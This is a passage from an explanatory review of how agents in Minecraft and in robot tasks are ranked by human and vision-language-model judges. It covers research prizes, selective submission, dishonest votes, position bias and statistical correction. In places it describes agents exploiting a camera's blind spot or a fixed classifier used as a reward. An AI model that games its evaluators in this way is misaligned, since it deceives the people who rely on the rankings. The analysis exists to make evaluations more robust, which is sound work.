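
For this reason Milani and colleagues kept separate research prizes. Each adviser to the competition read descriptions of the teams' methods, watched videos of their agents and chose one team to receive $1,000. The advisers could also look at the scores.

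| Team | Research prizes | Place in the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| UniTeam | 2 | 2nd |
| KABasalt | 2 | 11th |
| KAIROS | 1 | 9th |
| GoUp | 0 | 1st |

The advisers generally preferred elegant and ambitious approaches, even when these scored low. They were assessing something different from the paid judges, and they had the information they needed to do so. Milani and colleagues considered strict rules on methods as an alternative, but such rules take work to enforce and need constant clarification. The prizes were a sensible compromise, though the $14,000 for the top three places still gave teams a stronger reason to please the judges.

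The argument that judges define the task applies only in a contest. A robot's owner wants the object in the robot's hand, whatever a judge thought the video showed. If a developer trains an agent on the choices of people who watch through one camera, the agent may learn to exploit that camera's blind spot. In an evaluation, similar judges watching through the same camera will then reward the fault instead of detecting it.

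Judges used for evaluation should therefore know more than the people whose choices trained the agent. Lang and colleagues mention mixing cheap judgements from partial views with expensive ones from full views. An organiser could have most judges watch the ordinary video and give other judges a random sample of pairs with every camera angle and the state log. If the two groups often disagree about the same agent, its ranking depends partly on what the ordinary video leaves out.

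New tasks help too. Milani and colleagues warn that publishing their data and code may lead researchers to overfit to the few BASALT tasks, which would give a false impression of progress.

### Public arenas

Public arenas give developers further ways to influence a ranking, because they stay open while developers submit new systems. For example, a developer can enter several versions of a system and publish only the best result, a practice called selective submission. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each receives 56 decisive comparisons against evenly matched opponents of known strength. Each Bradley-Terry rating then has a standard error of about 0.27. The highest of the ten ratings will on average be about 0.41 too high, which would imply a 60 percent chance of beating an equally good agent.

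The remedy is to choose the version, then rate it again with new comparisons. BASALT came close to this in 2022. Its 63 teams made 504 submissions, about eight each, but a lucky grade on the provisional leaderboard did not count towards the prizes.

People can also influence an arena by voting dishonestly. Random votes mostly pull the ratings together, but votes for one particular agent do more harm. If agents A and B are equal and someone who always picks A casts a tenth of the decisive votes, A will win 55 percent of the time. Detecting a difference that small takes nearly 800 decisive comparisons, so the cheating would be hard to notice from the result alone.

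*RoboArena* lists dishonest evaluators among the problems not yet investigated. The planned public service gives evaluators one credit for each comparison they run, which they can spend on having other people test their own policies. This is a good way to share the work, but it means many evaluators will be competitors. Policy names are hidden from them, but developers are expected to host their own policies, so an evaluator could tell whether theirs was being tested by checking whether their server was receiving requests. The organisers could prevent this by never assigning evaluators a pair that includes their own policy. The published results came from policies that were already public, so they provide little evidence of how the system would cope with such incentives.

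The researchers also cite recent evidence that over-optimisation has affected crowd-sourced evaluations. They think this is less likely in robotics for now because the policies are still limited, but they recommend checking whether the rankings continue to match how well robots seem to work in practice. That check will matter more as developers gain more from a high ranking.

### Whose preferences count

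Even attentive judges with full information can want different things, and a single ranking combines their preferences in whatever proportions the organiser recruited them. Suppose 70 percent of casual players prefer house A to house B, but only 20 percent of expert builders do. House A wins if more than 60 percent of the answers come from casual players, and house B wins if fewer do. Neither result is a mistake, but readers need to know who answered to interpret it.

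BASALT's readers know very little about the judges' backgrounds, because the organisers collected no demographic information. Milani and colleagues point out that this protected the workers' privacy. The form asked for at least five hours' experience of Minecraft, and the instructions were only in English. A judge with five hours in the game may look mainly at whether a house stands up and miss that its roof is wrong for the village, which an experienced builder may notice.

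*MIND-V* used 30 volunteers with backgrounds in computer vision, robotics or related engineering. They may be better than most people at spotting impossible physics, but they may also forgive awkward behaviour that would annoy someone at home.

An organiser could learn much of what matters about the judges without identifying them. Two optional questions, about hours played and building experience, would allow separate rankings from novices and experts. The choice of judges would matter less if the rankings matched, and the organiser could publish both if they differed.

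Even without such questions, someone could reanalyse the BASALT answers by giving each worker, rather than each answer, equal weight. This would make the ratings noisier, because some workers gave very few answers, but it would show whether the order of the teams depends on the tastes of the workers who gave the most answers.

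## Using models as judges

A model can judge the recordings instead of a person. It can choose the better of two recordings of the same task, as a human judge does, or give a single recording a score, such as progress from 0 to 100. Researchers then rank the agents by fitting a rating model to the choices or by averaging the scores.

Most recent model judges are vision-language models. They receive the task description and a series of still frames from each video. If the attempt took place in a simulator, researchers can add facts that a camera may miss, such as where each object is and what the robot is touching.

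Still frames can miss brief events. Suppose a model receives 144 frames of a 12-minute Minecraft recording, or one every five seconds. If the agent attacks a villager for half a second, there is only a 10 percent chance that a frame shows it.

### The Navigation Turing Test

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) tested automatic judges on the narrower question of which of two players looks more human. They recorded people and agents running to a marked spot in a big-budget 3D video game. The agents reached the spot reliably, so success rates could not be used to judge how human they looked.

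Sixty people each watched ten pairs of videos side by side and said which video in each pair was more likely to show a human player. For half the participants, six pairs compared a human with the "hybrid" agent, which received a coarse depth image of the scene. For the other half, six pairs compared a human with the "symbolic" agent, which mainly received its own position and the direction and distance of the goal. The other four pairs compared the two agents.

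The judges picked the real person over the hybrid agent 84 percent of the time and over the symbolic agent 77 percent of the time. When they compared the two agents directly, they found the hybrid agent more human-like 78 percent of the time in the first group but only 62 percent in the second. The researchers had matched the videos' characteristics across the groups, so they suspect that the other pairs the judges saw influenced their answers.

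Devlin and colleagues then tested six classifiers, each of which took one recording and estimated the probability that a person had made it. They trained the classifiers on who had really made each recording and kept the judges' answers for testing. The two best classifiers were right 85 percent of the time and the worst 58 percent. In every pair with a real person, most judges had picked that person, so being right was the same as agreeing with the majority.

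When both players were agents, all six classifiers agreed poorly with the judges. There were only eight such pairs, too few to measure the agreement precisely, but the result is plausible because a classifier could learn from the training labels to tell people from agents, but not to tell which of two agents looked more human. This limitation matters because anyone developing an agent mostly needs to compare it with other agents.

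The two best classifiers used only the player's position at each moment, while those that used video frames probably overfitted to their training examples. A classifier's judgments can therefore match people's even when they are based on very different information. An agent that followed a human-looking route while its camera shook would probably pass as human to a position-only classifier but not to a person.

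Small details of a recording can reveal whether the player is human. The human players had to end their recordings by hand, so they stood still for a moment at the end. The researchers cut the last one to three seconds of those videos. Otherwise, a video classifier could have learned to identify human players by the pause.

### Training a judge on BASALT's answers

Milani and colleagues proposed training automatic judges on the human comparisons released in BEDD. Nobody seems to have published such a judge, or tested an existing vision-language model against those comparisons. Nobody seems to have published a similar test on recordings of agents that use a computer either, so the evidence on current models comes from work on robots.

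Anyone who trains a model on BEDD will have to split the data carefully, because each recording appears in roughly nine answers. If a researcher set aside a random tenth of the answers for testing, the model would already have seen nearly all of the test recordings in training. It could score well by memorising that GoUp's recordings usually win.

A better test would leave whole players and whole seeds out of the training data. With three of the 17 players left out, 91 of the 136 pairs of players remain for training, or about 2,000 answers if they are spread evenly across pairs. That is a small number for learning to judge four different tasks, so fine-tuning a model already trained on video would make more sense than training one from scratch.

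### Scoring one recording

Jangir and colleagues collected the largest set of human comparisons yet checked against a model judge's scores for robots. They compared six robot policies in simulated scenes they rebuilt from videos of real robots. Their benchmark has one hundred basic scenes and hundreds of variations with different backgrounds, colours or object positions.

People on Mechanical Turk made 8,749 comparisons. To qualify, they had to correctly judge at least eight of ten pairs that each had an obvious winner. Before answering each comparison, they described what both robots had done.

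The model judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each frame it scored, it received the instruction, the images, object positions and contacts at the start, the robot's movements since then, and the same information about the current moment. It returned a progress score from 0 to 100. The prompt included a rule to lower the score if the robot undid an earlier step or severely damaged something.

Each recording's score was the average over the last 30 percent of its frames. This penalises a robot that finishes the task and then knocks everything over, which *RoboArena*'s furthest-progress score does not. It can also penalise a slow robot. If a robot stays at 40 until it finishes with a tenth of the frames left, it scores 60, while a robot that finished before the last 30 percent scores 100.

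The model's scores put the six policies in the same order as the human comparisons. A random order would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching, so the scores very likely measure something people care about. But a matching order doesn't show how often the model is right about a single recording, since its mistakes can cancel out over many scenes.

The researchers also plotted the model's scores for individual recordings against people's scores. The two rose together, and more closely when the model received the simulator's state as well as the images. This supports adding the state, but the researchers do not give a correlation coefficient in the text, so it is hard to compare this judge with others.

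All of the human comparisons came from 70 scenes based on one dataset, Bridge, where the policies performed best. The results on the other two datasets rest on the model's scores alone. In scenes from one of these, RH20T, the policy Octo scored well by slowly lowering its arm onto the table, where the object happened to be in the way. (The main text instead ranks another policy, RoboVLM, first on RH20T, so the published accounts conflict.) The researchers learned that Octo had succeeded by luck when they examined its behaviour, so it is worth watching some of the recordings behind any surprising score.

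A model can also give a high grade to a robot that did the wrong task. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that was supposed to put an onion into a pot but instead put an egg on the pot and left the onion on the table. The correct grade was 1 out of 5, but two general vision-language models gave it a 5, and two models trained to grade robots gave it a 4 and a 5. The researchers chose this example to show the advantage of their own judge, which gave a 1, so it does not show how common such mistakes are.

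Their grading scale measures only the final state. A robot that breaks a glass and clears the pieces off the table could still get full marks for moving a plate. Organisers who care about harm along the way need to ask a separate question about it, as BASALT's did.

### Choosing between two recordings

In *R2S-Eval*, the model compares two videos in two steps. It first describes each video separately, covering the robot's smoothness, continuity, task success and control of force. It then has to choose A or B from the descriptions alone. People can read the descriptions to see what the choice was based on, but anything the model left out cannot affect the result.

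When describing success, the model is instructed to assess only the actions that the robot visibly attempts, without assuming any further goals. If the task is to put a cup on a plate, and the robot lifts the cup neatly but never tries to place it, the model might describe the attempt as successful. The model also receives the name of the task, which may prevent this mistake.

The researchers tested eight openly available models on recordings of six policies. Some recordings came from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. The others showed seven tabletop tasks the researchers had rebuilt in a simulator to match a real robot's workspace. Each model compared each of the 15 pairs of policies up to 2,000 times in both settings. At the price of BASALT's answers, 30,000 human comparisons would have cost about $146,000.

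To check the models, three people compared 200 pairs in each setting. The researchers took the majority vote as the human answer.

| Model judge | Agreement with people, LIBERO | Agreement with people, rebuilt tasks | Rating of π0.5 | Rating of X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 80.5% | 90.0% | 34.4 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.5% | 91.5% | 31.7 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 28.0 | 34.5 |
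| LLaVA-OV-1.5-4B | 85.0% | 88.5% | 28.4 | 30.5 |
| LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B | 83.0% | 90.0% | 31.2 | 28.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.0% | 92.0% | 34.5 | 30.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.0% | 93.0% | 30.1 | 33.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.0% | 90.5% | 31.3 | 28.6 |

The last two columns give the ratings of the two strongest policies on the rebuilt tasks, scaled so that the ratings of all six policies add up to 100. The models' agreement with people averages 82.9 percent on LIBERO. For the rebuilt tasks, the published average is 91.9 percent, but the eight figures in the table average 90.9. In the Qwen family, larger models agreed more with people, but this was not consistently true in the other two families.

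Five of the model judges ranked π0.5 first and three ranked X-VLA first. On the real robot, X-VLA succeeded in 92 of 140 attempts and π0.5 in 89, which is too close to show which is better. But the confidence intervals make each judge's ratings look much more certain than they are. The intervals are less than 2 points wide on average, while X-VLA's rating varies by 9 points between judges.

The intervals are narrow because they measure only the variation from one comparison to the next. A model can easily make thousands of comparisons, which soon makes the effect of this variation tiny but does not remove the model's biases. Using several models as judges and publishing the spread of their ratings would give a more realistic idea of the uncertainty.

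### Order and ties

Vision-language models can favour a video because of its position. When the researchers swapped the labels A and B and repeated the comparison, the models chose the same video 91.5 percent of the time. In close cases, they leaned slightly towards A. The test reused the written descriptions, so it measured only the effect of order on the final choice. *R2S-Eval* guards against position bias by assigning the positions at random.

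Wang and colleagues instruct the model to analyse video B before video A and to ignore the order of presentation. They do not publish measurements of the order effect, so it is unclear how much these instructions help. It is safer to run every comparison in both orders. If the choice changes with the order, the organiser can count the comparison as a draw. This also makes it possible to record that two videos are close when the judge must always pick a winner.

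Rules for ties also differ. *R2S-Eval* doesn't let the model declare a tie. Wang and colleagues allow one only when both videos show the same level of completion and the model finds no meaningful difference. They restrict ties because a tie gives little information about which recording should rank higher.

Under a strict rule, trivial differences can decide the ranking. In the earlier example, people called 80 draws, 15 wins for A and 5 for B. A model that can't call draws has to pick a winner in those 80 cases as well. If it chooses A in 60 of them because A moves a little more smoothly, and agrees with people on the 20 cases they decided, A ends up with 75 wins. The ranking will then show a clear lead for A, even though people mostly saw no difference.

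The written criteria can also change the winner. Wang and colleagues have the model judge by the final state and consider smoothness only when the results are similar. The *R2S-Eval* instructions list smoothness and continuity before task completion but don't rank the criteria by importance. If a jerky robot finishes the task and a smooth one just misses, the same model could pick a different winner under each set of instructions.

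### When scores and choices conflict

A model that both scores videos and compares them in pairs may give inconsistent results. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, do both on the same robot videos so they could train smaller judges on its answers. In about 20 percent of the pairs, it gave the higher score to the video it had judged worse in the direct comparison.

They trusted the comparisons and changed the scores to fit. For example, suppose the comparisons rank four recordings P, Q, R, S from worst to best, but their scores are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The scores of Q and R are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, rounded up to 3. The new scores are 1, 3, 3 and 5, which no longer contradict the comparisons.

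People's answers gave some support for this choice. On 1,000 test examples, the trained judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.42, and its comparisons at 0.55. Comparisons also did better than scores for every other model the researchers tested.

Consistent scores can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if the comparisons are biased, the method passes the bias on to the scores. If a model favours fast robots when comparing two videos, its corrected scores will too. The scores and comparisons will then agree, so a user will no longer see a mismatch that could have warned of a problem.

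### What agreement with people shows

People disagree, so no model can agree with all of them. In *R2S-Eval*, all three people gave the same answer on 78.5 percent of the LIBERO pairs and 80 percent of the rebuilt-task pairs. Based on these figures, a fourth person would match the majority of the three on an estimated 86 to 91 percent of LIBERO pairs and 87 to 92 percent of rebuilt-task pairs. The lower estimates apply if people disagree only on pairs where everyone is guessing, and the upper estimates apply if anyone can make a mistake on any pair.

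By this standard, the models did about as well as another person on the rebuilt tasks and slightly worse on LIBERO. With only 200 pairs per setting, each agreement rate could easily be off by 4 or 5 percentage points.

Easy pairs can also make a judge look better than it is. In 67 of the 200 pairs, one robot succeeded and the other failed. If people always prefer the robot that succeeded, a program that only detects success and guesses at random on the other pairs would agree with them about 67 percent of the time. If the models got all 67 of these pairs right, they agreed with people on only about 74 percent of the remaining LIBERO pairs. The remaining pairs matter most because success rate can't distinguish between the two robots in them.

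The same model can agree with people at very different rates in different tests. Qwen3-VL-4B agreed with people on 80.5 and 90.0 percent of pairs in *R2S-Eval*. When Wang and colleagues tested it on pairs of robot videos, it matched 55.8 percent of the human labels, and further training raised this to 83.2 percent. The tests used different videos and prompts, and the labels from Wang and colleagues included ties, which makes a lucky guess less likely. An agreement rate therefore describes a model with a particular prompt on particular recordings, and it may not carry over to Minecraft.

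A model may also agree with people because both make the same mistake. A camera angle that fools people, as in OpenAI's false grasp, may fool a model too. A model that also receives the simulator's list of contacts could recognise the failed grasp, but its agreement rate would fall because people thought the grasp had succeeded. Where such data exist, organisers should check the model's judgments against them as well as against people's judgments.

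*R2S-Eval* gave people almost the same written criteria as the models. The agreement between people and models therefore shows that the models can apply those criteria much as people do, but not that people would have chosen the criteria themselves. Someone buying a robot, for example, might care much less about smoothness.

A model may agree with people on six familiar policies and still misjudge a new one that fails differently. This risk is greater if developers train their agents against the judge, because they can query a model far more often than they could ask people. Devlin and colleagues recommend against using their classifiers as a reward because an agent could learn to exploit a fixed classifier.

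### Correcting a model judge with human answers

An organiser can correct a model judge by having people judge a random sample of its comparisons. The model first makes all the comparisons between agents A and B. People then watch some of the same pairs, and the organiser uses the average difference between their answers and the model's to correct the full result:

$$\hat p = \bar m + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - m_i)$$

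Here $\hat p$ is the corrected share of comparisons that A wins, and $\bar m$ is the share that A wins according to the model. People judge $n$ of the comparisons. For each of these, $h_i$ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and 0.5 for a draw, and $m_i$ scores the model's judgment in the same way.

Suppose the model makes 5,000 comparisons and chooses A in 62 percent of them. In a random sample of 200 of these, the model chooses A 61 percent of the time and people choose A 54 percent. The model therefore chooses A about 7 points more often than people do, and the corrected share is 62 − 7 = 55 percent.

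If the model and the people disagree on 15 percent of the sample, the corrected share has a standard error of about 2.8 points, compared with 3.5 points from the 200 human answers alone. The organiser would need about 320 human answers to reach 2.8 points without the model. The model's 5,000 comparisons therefore save only about 120 human ones, which is still useful.

A model that agrees with people more often saves more human answers. If it agreed with them on 91 percent of pairs and favoured neither agent, 200 human answers would be about as informative as 500 without the model. At 75 percent agreement, it would save none when the two agents are about equally good. An organiser can estimate the saving from a small pilot before deciding whether to use the model.

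The sample used for the correction has to be random, because a sample of only difficult pairs would misrepresent the model's average error. The organiser can also ask people to judge the pairs on which the model changes its answer when the videos swap places. At the rate reported in *R2S-Eval*, that would be about 255 of 3,000 comparisons. People's answers can replace the model's on those pairs, as long as the organiser draws the random sample separately and applies the same replacement rule to it.

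The correction holds only for the agents in the sample. A model that favours A over B by 7 points may favour C over B by 2 points or not at all, so the sample should cover every pair of agents whose order matters. People need to judge a new sample whenever an agent joins the pool or the organiser changes the model or prompt.
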